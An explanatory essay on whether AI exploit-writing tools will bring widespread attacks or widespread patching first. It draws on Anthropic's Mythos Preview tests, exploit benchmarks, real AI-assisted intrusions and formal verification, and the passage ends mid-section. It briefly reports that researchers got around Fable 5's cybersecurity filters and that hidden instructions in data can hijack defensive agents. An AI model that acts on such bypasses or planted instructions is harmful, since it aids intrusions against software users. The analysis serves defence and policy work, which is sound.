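# Whether AI hacking tools will bring widespread exploitation or widespread patching first

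## How software flaws are found, fixed and attacked

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to gain access, steal data or cause damage. A patch is a software update that removes a flaw, and it protects a system only once someone installs it. For most of computing history, finding a serious flaw and writing an exploit for it took skills that few people had. In 2026 AI models became able to do both with little help. Attackers can use the models to break into systems, and the people who write and run software can use them to find and fix the same flaws. Specialists disagree about whether widespread exploitation or widespread patching will come first.

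### The life of a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a flaw that one of the company's AI models found in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. The flaw had been there for 17 years. It was in the code for NFS, which lets computers share files over a network. The code copied data from an incoming message into a 128-byte area of memory, starting 32 bytes in, which left 96 bytes of room, but the only length check allowed up to about 400 bytes. A sender could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the area and, with some care, take complete control of the machine from anywhere on the internet.

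Some flaws enter a program in stages. FFmpeg is a library that nearly every large video service relies on. In 2003, its programmers chose a particular number to mark parts of a picture as unassigned. This was harmless until 2010, when a reorganisation of the code allowed a specially built video to push a count up to that number, which causes the program to write outside its own memory. The flaw then survived 16 years of testing and human review.

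An attacker who finds the mistake can use it quietly from the day the code ships. A flaw that attackers know about before its maker has a fix is called a zero-day. (Carlini and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any flaw that nobody had found before.) Even careful owners have little defence against a zero-day, since there is no update to install.

People look for flaws by reading code, by running tools that check code for suspicious patterns, and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which make it crash. None of these methods finds every flaw. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this to a result in theoretical computer science that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether some path through it leads to a dangerous state. CSET also notes that most newly found flaws are variants of familiar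 ones, which suits AI models trained on large amounts of code and many old bug reports.

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask many copies of the model to find a vulnerability, pointing each copy at a different file. Each copy reads the code, looks for a possible mistake, runs the program to test it and writes a report. Another copy then checks whether the reported flaw is real and important.

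Someone who finds a flaw is still far from having a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. Standard protections at first seemed likely to block attacks on the FreeBSD flaw, and the researchers did not realize that none of them covered that piece of code until the model wrote a working exploit. Defenders therefore have reasons to write exploits too. Exploits show them which flaws are urgent and, according to CSET, help them test whether a fix works.

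A finder who wants a flaw fixed normally reports it to the maker in private and withholds the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. Anthropic's limit is 90 days plus a further 45. It also pays outside specialists to check serious reports before sending them, so that volunteers who maintain free software are not overwhelmed. This process takes time. By 7 April 2026, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's new model had found. Until a fix is out, users have no protection, and an attacker searching the same code may find the same flaw. How often that happens depends on the overlap, which is the share of the flaws found by one side that the other side also finds. A high overlap makes the wait more dangerous, but it also makes each fix more valuable, because the fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers had found.

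Writing the fix is hard because the programmer has to find the root cause, cover every route by which an attacker could reach it, and avoid slowing or breaking the rest of the program. CSET warns against the common mistake of blocking one exploit without removing the cause, which lets a slight variation get through.

The flaw is published along with the fix. Most publicly disclosed flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public list so that everyone can refer to them by the same name. The FreeBSD flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-4747. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups can issue these numbers, and can reserve one while a report is still private. A published entry must include a description of the flaw and at least one public reference.

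Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where to look. Suppose a maintainer repairs the FreeBSD flaw by adding a line that rejects any data longer than 96 bytes. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out which function was at fault and how much data overflows it. The attacker no longer has to search millions of lines for a mistake that may not exist. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Keeping source code secret offers some protection, because attackers must then compare compiled files, which are hard for people to read. However, current models can rebuild plausible source code from those files.

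From this point the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known, usually has a patch available, and is still present on many systems. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed on a given system, and AI may increase attackers' opportunities most during this period. Turning a public fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Given a CVE number and the public record of the code change, Claude Mythos Preview wrote each of two elaborate Linux exploits in under a day for less than $2,000.

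Owners may delay an update because it needs a restart or interrupts a service, and some equipment runs software that its maker no longer supports. Software makers also add delay, since they usually hold a fix for the next scheduled release unless attackers are already using the flaw. An owner who cannot patch can sometimes apply a workaround, a manual change that blocks the attack until an update arrives, or take the product off the network.

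The last stage is attack. The best-known public record of attacks is the known-exploited catalogue (KEV) of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), though private firms keep longer lists. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw enters the catalogue when it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has run malicious code against it without the owner's permission, and owners have a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, including attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept (code showing that an exploit is possible) do not count.

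Under these rules, a catalogue entry shows that attackers used a flaw, but not whether they hit one company or ten thousand. The catalogue also leaves out flaws for which owners have no clear remedy, however many attackers use them.

US federal agencies must fix the flaws in the catalogue by set deadlines. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) combined its earlier rules into a new directive that puts the riskiest flaws first and lets agencies defer the rest. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, and must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

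### What "first" means

A system is open to attack through a flaw from the day some attacker first has a working exploit until the day the system's owner installs the fix. If the owner has installed the fix by the day the exploit exists, the flaw never exposes the system. AI can lead to earlier exploits, because models find flaws and write exploits quickly. It can also lead to earlier fixes, because models help software makers find the flaw and draft the repair. The last steps, testing the update and installing it, depend mostly on the owner's staff and equipment.

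Whether exploitation or patching becomes widespread first depends partly on what counts as widespread patching. It can mean that defenders have found most of the flaws that matter, that makers have published fixes for them, or that owners have installed the fixes. These measures can differ widely. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that partners using Anthropic's model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Judged by discovery, that is a big start for the defence. But in April Anthropic had reported that under 1% of the flaws it found itself had been patched, which supports a much gloomier view, and neither figure measures how many fixes owners have installed.

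"Widespread exploitation" is just as vague. It can mean that attackers use more flaws, reach more victims, or do more damage. A spy agency might use fifty new flaws against one embassy each, while a criminal gang uses a single old one against thousands of firms. Damage need not track either number. One cyberattack in 2025 directly cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News.

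Whether patching or exploitation comes first can depend on what is compared. For example, software makers might use AI to publish fixes for most serious flaws within a year, while criminals use AI to turn those fixes into exploits against everyone who updates late. Patching would then come first if published fixes are compared with zero-days used, but exploitation would come first if installed fixes are compared with victims.

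An intrusion, meaning a step-by-step break-in to a live network, need not involve a software flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, reported in November 2026 that attackers with AI tools were getting in through neglected weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the centre's statement that these attackers were using neither new memory flaws nor known unpatched ones. A count of exploited flaws will miss these victims of AI-assisted hacking, and faster patching would not have protected them.

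The answer also depends on the period considered. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers once the security world has adjusted, but they expect the transition to be "tumultuous". Two people who agree on all the facts could still give opposite answers if one judges by the first year and the other by the first decade.

In its strictest form, the question is whether, as strong AI tools spread, owners will install fixes on most of the systems people depend on before attackers use the flaws to harm many more victims than they used to. This is the version that bears on whether people get hurt. Counts of flaws found, fixes published and CVE numbers issued are evidence about it, though some of that evidence is quite indirect.

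### How the question became urgent in 2026

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, noted growing evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in real cyber operations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It held the model back from general release and gave it to roughly 50 organisations to search important software for flaws, in an effort named Project Glasswing. The aim was to give defenders a head start, a period when they have an AI capability and most attackers do not. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to match the model in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic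 holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Counted from April, that range begins in October 2026.

A model of the same class reached the public sooner than that, with restrictions. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, the version reserved for approved defenders. Separate AI filters screen requests to Fable 5 and send those about cybersecurity to a weaker model. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

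In late October governments and companies rushed out updates after researchers, with AI help, found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports the NCSC's finding that attackers had, since September, been combining free AI tools made for testing a network's defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's supervision, so filters like those on Fable 5 do not restrict its users. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that on 5 December the FBI warned the American public of AI-run intrusions against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement.

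Some people who look at this record expect attackers to gain first, because AI shortens the time to a working exploit while owners install updates no faster than before. Others expect defenders to gain first, because they received the strongest models early and can repair their own code before attackers reach it. A third group considers the alarm an overreaction, like the one in January 2025, when investors sold off technology shares over a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

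## The case that attackers gain first

Most people who expect attackers to gain first accept that AI also helps defenders, but think attackers can use it sooner. Criminals and spies have long had more flaws available than time to exploit them, so a tool that saves labour helps them at once. Defenders must use the same tool to produce fixes, then get them installed across thousands of organisations, many of which struggle with routine updates. The argument is older than Claude Mythos Preview, but it was weaker before April 2026 because AI models were then much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

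### What Mythos Preview did in testing

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That favored defenders, who can fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it. A month later Carlini and colleagues reported that the gap had narrowed sharply with a newer model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code, all of which were fixed in the next version. The researchers measured how often each model could turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way 29 more times.

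The target was easier than a real browser because it was a test program that imitated one Firefox process without the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The 181 successful exploits broke through one layer of the browser, and an attacker would also need to get through the others.

Anthropic also runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for free software. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs, which neither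 earlier model did on any. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker can pay for many attempts.

The attempts are fairly cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary internet traffic. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library, cost about $10,000. A mid-sized criminal group could afford either search, as could many software makers.

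The tests also suggest that attackers may need less skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. In another test, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for more than half of those, wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

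In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered protections stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues conclude that protections that only make an attack tedious may become considerably weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly, while protections that block a step outright keep their value.

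Tests designed outside Anthropic give similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two academic benchmarks that use flaws already fixed. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview was able to run its own code through 21 of them, and no other model did so through any of them with the same standard tools. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With a two-hour limit and some protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, but finds the gain in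 discovering flaws much less clear.

### Why attackers were short of labour

Timothée Chauvin, a researcher who worked with Epoch AI on that assessment, expects the distinction between exploitable and exploited flaws to disappear if AI writes the exploits. About 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were rated "critical", but CISA added only about 240 flaws to its known-exploited catalogue that year. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin attributes most of the difference to attackers' lack of time. If AI removes that limit, attacks could multiply even if nobody finds new flaws.

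The factor of 17 is a rough guide. As Chauvin acknowledges, it assumes that every critical flaw is a good one to exploit, which a severity rating does not establish. The 240 additions also include older and lower-rated flaws, and the catalogue misses attacks that nobody recorded. Still, other estimates also suggest that attackers leave a large share of flaws unexploited. According to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article on the national-security law site Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws.

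A more serious objection is that attackers may ignore most flaws because they do not need them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that the large initial effort of writing an exploit leads attackers to put off using new flaws. AI reduces that effort, but an attacker whose old exploit still opens enough machines gains little from another. On this view, AI helps attackers most when their old exploits stop working. It would then offset part of what defenders gain by patching faster, because a gang that loses one exploit could quickly replace it.

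The shortage of labour also protected small targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the choice facing a criminal group with a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Suppose a group can earn $2 from each of an obscure program's 10,000 users, or $20,000 in total. If the exploit takes $50,000 worth of expert time, the group would lose money, so it leaves the program alone. If a model can develop the exploit for $2,000, the group makes $18,000. A program with ten million users was always worth the expert's time, so attackers concentrated on popular software even though its makers defended it better.

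AI can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals who infect thousands of computers usually treat every victim alike, for example by encrypting all the files and demanding a ransom, because reading each victim's files would take too long. The 2025 paper tested whether a language model could do the reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. The model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct, while a conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. With no human help, a model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Searching for passwords and similar data cost $60 to $100 with the language model and $1.50 with the conventional tool, so the model was not always worth the money in 2025. The researchers expected falling prices to change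 that.

Owners of small targets also have to weigh the cost of finding flaws against the benefit. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an administrator of the discussion site LessWrong warned its users not to store sensitive information there. The post, *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, describes a small team that often chooses speed over security. It says the site is not a valuable target and that a break-in would most likely lead to an automated search for passwords and cryptocurrency keys. The team had no immediate plan to audit its code because an audit still cost too much, but it expected to fix most problems that publicly available models could easily spot.

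Defenders are also short of labour, which is the best general reply to the argument that attackers gain first. About 48,000 flaws were published in 2025, and Chauvin notes that organisations commonly have tens of thousands of unfixed instances. Chauvin sees one important defensive use for exploit writing, sorting the real and urgent flaws from the rest more quickly. Who gains first then depends on how much of each side's work AI can take over. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of US experts, concludes that finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people are easy to speed up. Checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining software are harder to speed up, because that work involves many systems and departments.

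### Writing an exploit offline and breaking in live

Attackers need labour both to write exploits and to break into live networks, and AI has not advanced equally on the two jobs. They can write an exploit offline, on a private copy of the software, but a live network's owner may be watching it.

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested how well AI agents could write exploits offline, and reported the results in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He had agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, under six sets of conditions with various protections switched on. They produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets and Opus 4.5 under four. Most tasks took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.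 QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of a major browser's JavaScript engine, so the experiment does not show what the models could do against Chrome or Firefox.

Heelan's explanation of these results has held up better than the numbers. If an AI agent can search for a solution by itself and quickly check whether it has found one, attackers can scale up the task by buying computing power instead of hiring people. Exploit writing fits well because the agent can run the exploit and see whether it gains the forbidden access. Failed attempts cost only money, and defenders don't see them.

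An intruder in a live network has to move from machine to machine, stay hidden and copy data out, and one wrong step may lead the owner to notice and shut the intruder out. Heelan therefore thought the QuickJS results revealed little about live intrusion. He suggested watching the work of engineers who keep large online services running, which has the same difficulty because one bad command can delete a company's main database. If companies sold agents that fully automated this work, he reasoned, similar agents could probably carry out intrusions.

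More direct evidence came in April from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed AISI's second simulation, of an industrial plant. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the tests left out what Heelan expected to make live intrusion hard.

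Real intrusions fill part of that gap. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026. According to IAPS, the attacker used it to scout the networks, adapt exploits and copy out data, and in under two months broke into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizen records. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against about 30 organisations, but Just Security notes that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. These cases show that agents can help attackers inside real networks, but they give less reason to think that agents can stay hidden from an alert security team.

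Chauvin thinks AI favours attackers in both exploit development and live intrusion, for different reasons. Exploits mainly help people who want to break in, but this advantage should shrink as defenders find and fix the flaws worth exploiting. Live intrusion by AI does not depend on new flaws, and it threatens the many organisations that were never worth a skilled intruder's time. Chauvin also expects criminals to build AI agents into malware that can adapt to each computer it reaches and write convincing messages to the owner's contacts.

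Defenders have an advantage in a live network because they control it. They can record what happens on every machine, and an intruder must eventually do something visible, such as encrypting files or sending out large amounts of data. Defenders can also use the same kind of agent to attack their own network first. IAPS points out that such tests used to need scarce experts and cost more than many organisations could afford. These measures only help if somebody is watching the network and acts on the results.

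### The organisations that lag behind

Many organisations are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that debates about whether AI favours attack or defence assume that defenders will respond to a growing threat. They call organisations "trailing-edge" if they rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. The survey may overstate the problem, since a firm with no written policy may still receive automatic updates.

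Large companies can also be slow to patch. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. The US credit-reporting company Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. Years earlier, an audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of its systems.

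Murphy and Stone then argue that this kind of neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Intrusions needed skilled people at nearly every stage, such people were scarce, and some of them feared prison, so a firm could expect to escape notice. Murphy and Stone also doubt that fear of a government response, which AI does not remove, will keep criminals from very damaging attacks. They argue that restraint becomes harder to maintain as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, later denied having meant to cause fuel shortages.

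The third step is that AI weakens each of these protections. Novices can direct agents that do the skilled work. Hackers also show fewer of the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify them. How far this goes depends on which models criminals can get. A company that runs a commercial model can see what its users ask for, which is how Anthropic exposed the Chinese operation of 2025. The maker of an open-weight model gets no record of what its users ask for.

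Fourth, Murphy and Stone expect AI's help for defenders to reach these organisations last. They grant that AI could make a real difference. A system that kept a live inventory of Equifax's software, for example, would probably have found the forgotten application. But networks differ, so each company must fit such a system to its own, which takes money and staff. Writing fixes faster helps less, because makers already fix most reported flaws in time and the delay comes when users have to install the fixes.

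The best reply is that lagging organisations can become safer without becoming good at security themselves. They buy most of their software, so they benefit when a large maker fixes its products, and Just Security suggests that many may move to cloud services run by a few well-defended companies. The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, doubts that this will reach far enough. He expects county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts to stay unpatched for years. Both can be right about different equipment, because a water utility can move its email to the cloud fairly easily, but not the controllers on its pumps. In a survey of 150 industrial operators that IAPS cites, only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Nearly half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and nearly half named worries about downtime.

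Defenders fear downtime because a faulty update can stop a hospital's computers as surely as an attack can, so they have to test each change. Attackers can tolerate mistakes. Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that if a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential, while attackers face no such constraint. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that if the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they own, while an attacker can aim it at one part.

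However, getting through one weak point is seldom enough, despite the saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once. For example, AISI's network has 32 steps, and Mythos Preview failed to exploit the Linux kernel from outside. Mistakes matter little in mass attacks and offline work, but in a live intrusion they alert the owner, and Cheng and colleagues note that a real exploit may get only one try. Costs do not always favour the attacker either. When a software maker pays for one thorough search and fixes what it finds, every user who installs the update benefits, whereas rival attackers must each pay for their own search.

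The last step in Murphy and Stone's argument is that organisations tend to raise their security spending after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and modernising old systems can take years even with enough money. Publicity could frighten managers into acting before an attack, but they would still need the specialists, so Murphy and Stone want governments to subsidise security services for small organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries, some of which may face better-equipped attackers before they can use AI defences.

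### A lead that most expect to be temporary

Few of these writers think that attackers will stay ahead. Carlini and colleagues expect the long run to favour defenders, partly because they think models will remove flaws before new code ships. Chauvin also expects defenders to win the contest over software flaws, after "a bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027". Murphy and Stone expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. The National Academies predict a near-term advantage for attackers and say only that defenders may gain a lasting one later. Blank says attackers lead "for now", but he hopes for a new balance rather than predicting one.

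The disagreement with optimists is thus mostly about how long the transition lasts and how much damage attackers do in the meantime. The transition may have no single end date. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* weighs nine common arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage, and finds the field too varied for one answer. In Chauvin's forecast, live intrusions may remain a serious problem long after useful flaws become scarce, and could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

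## The case that defenders gain first

People who expect defenders to gain first point out that defenders control the software. Attackers can only look for mistakes in a program, but its maker can search the code before anyone outside has a copy, fix a flaw once for every user, and work openly with other companies. AI speeds up both sides, and optimists think the defenders' existing advantages will decide which side benefits more.

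### What makers can do and attackers cannot

A software maker's repairs add up over the years, while an exploit loses its value as users install the fix. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes that a defender who fixes an exploitable flaw denies it to attackers "forever". That is slightly too strong, because later changes can introduce new mistakes, as happened with FFmpeg in 2010. Schneier expects attackers who hold a rare exploit either to use it sparingly to avoid notice, or to use it on as many victims as possible before a fix appears.

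Software makers can also search their code before attackers do. Chauvin distinguishes flaws in software that people already use from flaws that the maker catches before release. Fixing a flaw before release leaves no patch gap, because users have nothing to install and attackers have no published fix to study. If a maker and an attacker spend the same amount running the same model over the same code, the maker will already have removed most of what the attacker's search would have found. The attacker then has to pay for a longer search or a better model.

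Defenders can share costs too. Schneier suggests that companies could pool the flaws they find, and perhaps pay each other for them, so that one company's discovery quickly protects everyone who runs the same software. Criminals can do less of this, because an exploit is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. But Schneier notes that attackers already spread their costs by using one flaw against many targets, and that fixing a flaw in shared code often takes cooperation among all the companies whose products contain it.

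Developers' advantage over outsiders comes less from having a program's source code than from knowing what the program is supposed to do. Anyone can read open-source code, and models can rebuild plausible source code for other products, but the intended behavior will be harder for outsiders to learn. Knowing it helps find logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, for example by letting one user take over another's files. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reading the unrepaired code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule applied. With a second method, in which the model tries to argue step by step that the code always obeys the rule, being told the rule raised the total from eight bugs to all 21.

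The people who wrote a program know its rules, so they should get more out of the same model than a stranger would. The test exaggerates their advantage, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the code broke. Real developers have many rules, often unwritten, and do not know which one the code breaks. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that written documentation becomes more valuable for this reason, since it can guide an AI agent's search. Strangers are also catching up, as Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without being told the rules. It may have remembered some of them, because recent models recognised most of the bugs disclosed by 2024, but it also found five of the nine that no model recognised.

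### Anthropic's forecast of a new equilibrium

The best-known forecast that defenders will win comes from Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic. They write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them, so the advantage will go to whichever side gets more out of the tools. In the short term that could be attackers, if AI companies release strong models carelessly. The researchers expect that once both sides have adapted, defenders will have the advantage by using their resources more efficiently and fixing mistakes before new code ships. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, which also raised fears of helping attackers and is now a standard defence.

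They expect the years before that to be difficult even if AI companies are careful. They advise defenders to start searching their code with models already on sale, because learning to use the tools takes time, and to decide now what to do if someone finds a critical flaw in an old product that nobody supports. They also recommend letting models do much of the work of investigating break-ins, because faster discovery of flaws will bring more attacks than staff can handle. The researchers think computer security, after about twenty years of relative stability, may need a complete redesign.

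The forecast has no date, and the tests of April 2026 could not confirm it because they measured what one model could do to the software of the time. The forecast depends on software makers paying for thorough searches for vulnerabilities before each release. Makers often bear little of the cost when criminals break into their customers' systems, so some may not pay for these searches unless customers or governments demand it.

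### Schneier's conditions

Schneier's April 2026 essay is often more hopeful than Anthropic's forecast, but he presents it as deliberate speculation about how things might go well. Its title refers to programs that an AI writes on request for one person or company, who may delete them after use. Attackers usually cannot get a copy of such a program to study. It may not exist for long, and an exploit for it would not work on anyone else's program. But he adds that many of these programs will stay on networks for years, and that some will end up in shared libraries where attackers can download them.

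In the most hopeful version, AI agents continuously scan all the software on a network and repair flaws as they find them. That would require new licence agreements, because software companies currently decide when their customers get fixes. Schneier says nobody knows whether several other conditions will be met. AI would have to write much safer code than it did in April, when its programs were generally full of flaws. It would also have to produce reliable updates that customers install quickly. The remaining flaws would have to be rare and hard to find, and much would depend on how well attackers cooperate.

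Schneier's last condition concerns the security of the defensive AI. Attackers can change what a model does by hiding instructions in the data it reads, and Schneier doubts that anyone will ever fully solve this problem. An agent with permission to rewrite software across a company would be a tempting target.

Schneier's other writing is less optimistic. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), on Schneier's blog, describes a balance that had long favoured attackers and that AI threatened to tip completely. Three weeks after the optimistic essay, Schneier and Raghavan answered the question of who benefits with "The defense eventually, probably", and warned of perhaps a few years of constant hacks first. By May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier wrote of a "deluge" of flaws that AI models were finding and exploiting. Schneier therefore supports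 the view that defenders will probably win in the end, but not that they will gain first.

### How AI writes and tests a fix

The work begins with checking that a reported flaw is real. For flaws that corrupt memory, the tool Address Sanitizer detects the faulty access when the program runs, so a model can check its own suspicions. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all of them described real flaws. Mythos Preview also judged the severity of flaws fairly well. In 198 of its reports, outside specialists agreed exactly with its severity rating 89% of the time. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* (November 2026) cites a Microsoft tool that took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux.

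The model can then draft a change to the code, rerun the exploit to see if it still works, and run the program's usual tests to see if anything else broke. Schneier and Raghavan expect developers to do this continuously, with agents attacking a working copy of the system until they have ruled out false alarms and confirmed the fixes. People still check the result. When Anthropic began using Opus 4.6 to repair open-source software, human reviewers went through the patches first.

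Fixes are harder to test than exploits, because only a proof, and no number of passed tests, can show that a fix stops every variation of the attack. Schneier is therefore less confident in AI's ability to patch flaws than in its ability to find them.

### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always has some property. In the FreeBSD flaw, for example, the function copies *n* bytes into a 128-byte area, starting 32 bytes in. The copy stays inside the area if 32 + *n* ≤ 128, so *n* can be at most 96. A fuzzer can try only some of the possible messages, while a proof has to show that *n* ≤ 96 whenever the program reaches the copy, whatever the message. The proof fails for the original code because the length check let through about 400 bytes, and the failed proof helps locate the flaw. Once the code rejects anything longer than 96 bytes,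 the proof succeeds for every possible message.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). AI can now do much of this work. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), a model may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The claim in the attackers' case that only attackers can tolerate AI mistakes therefore doesn't apply to proofs, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

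In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported the largest demonstration so far. They started with existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds data to one part of a library. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements that the test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, and then wrote the proofs.

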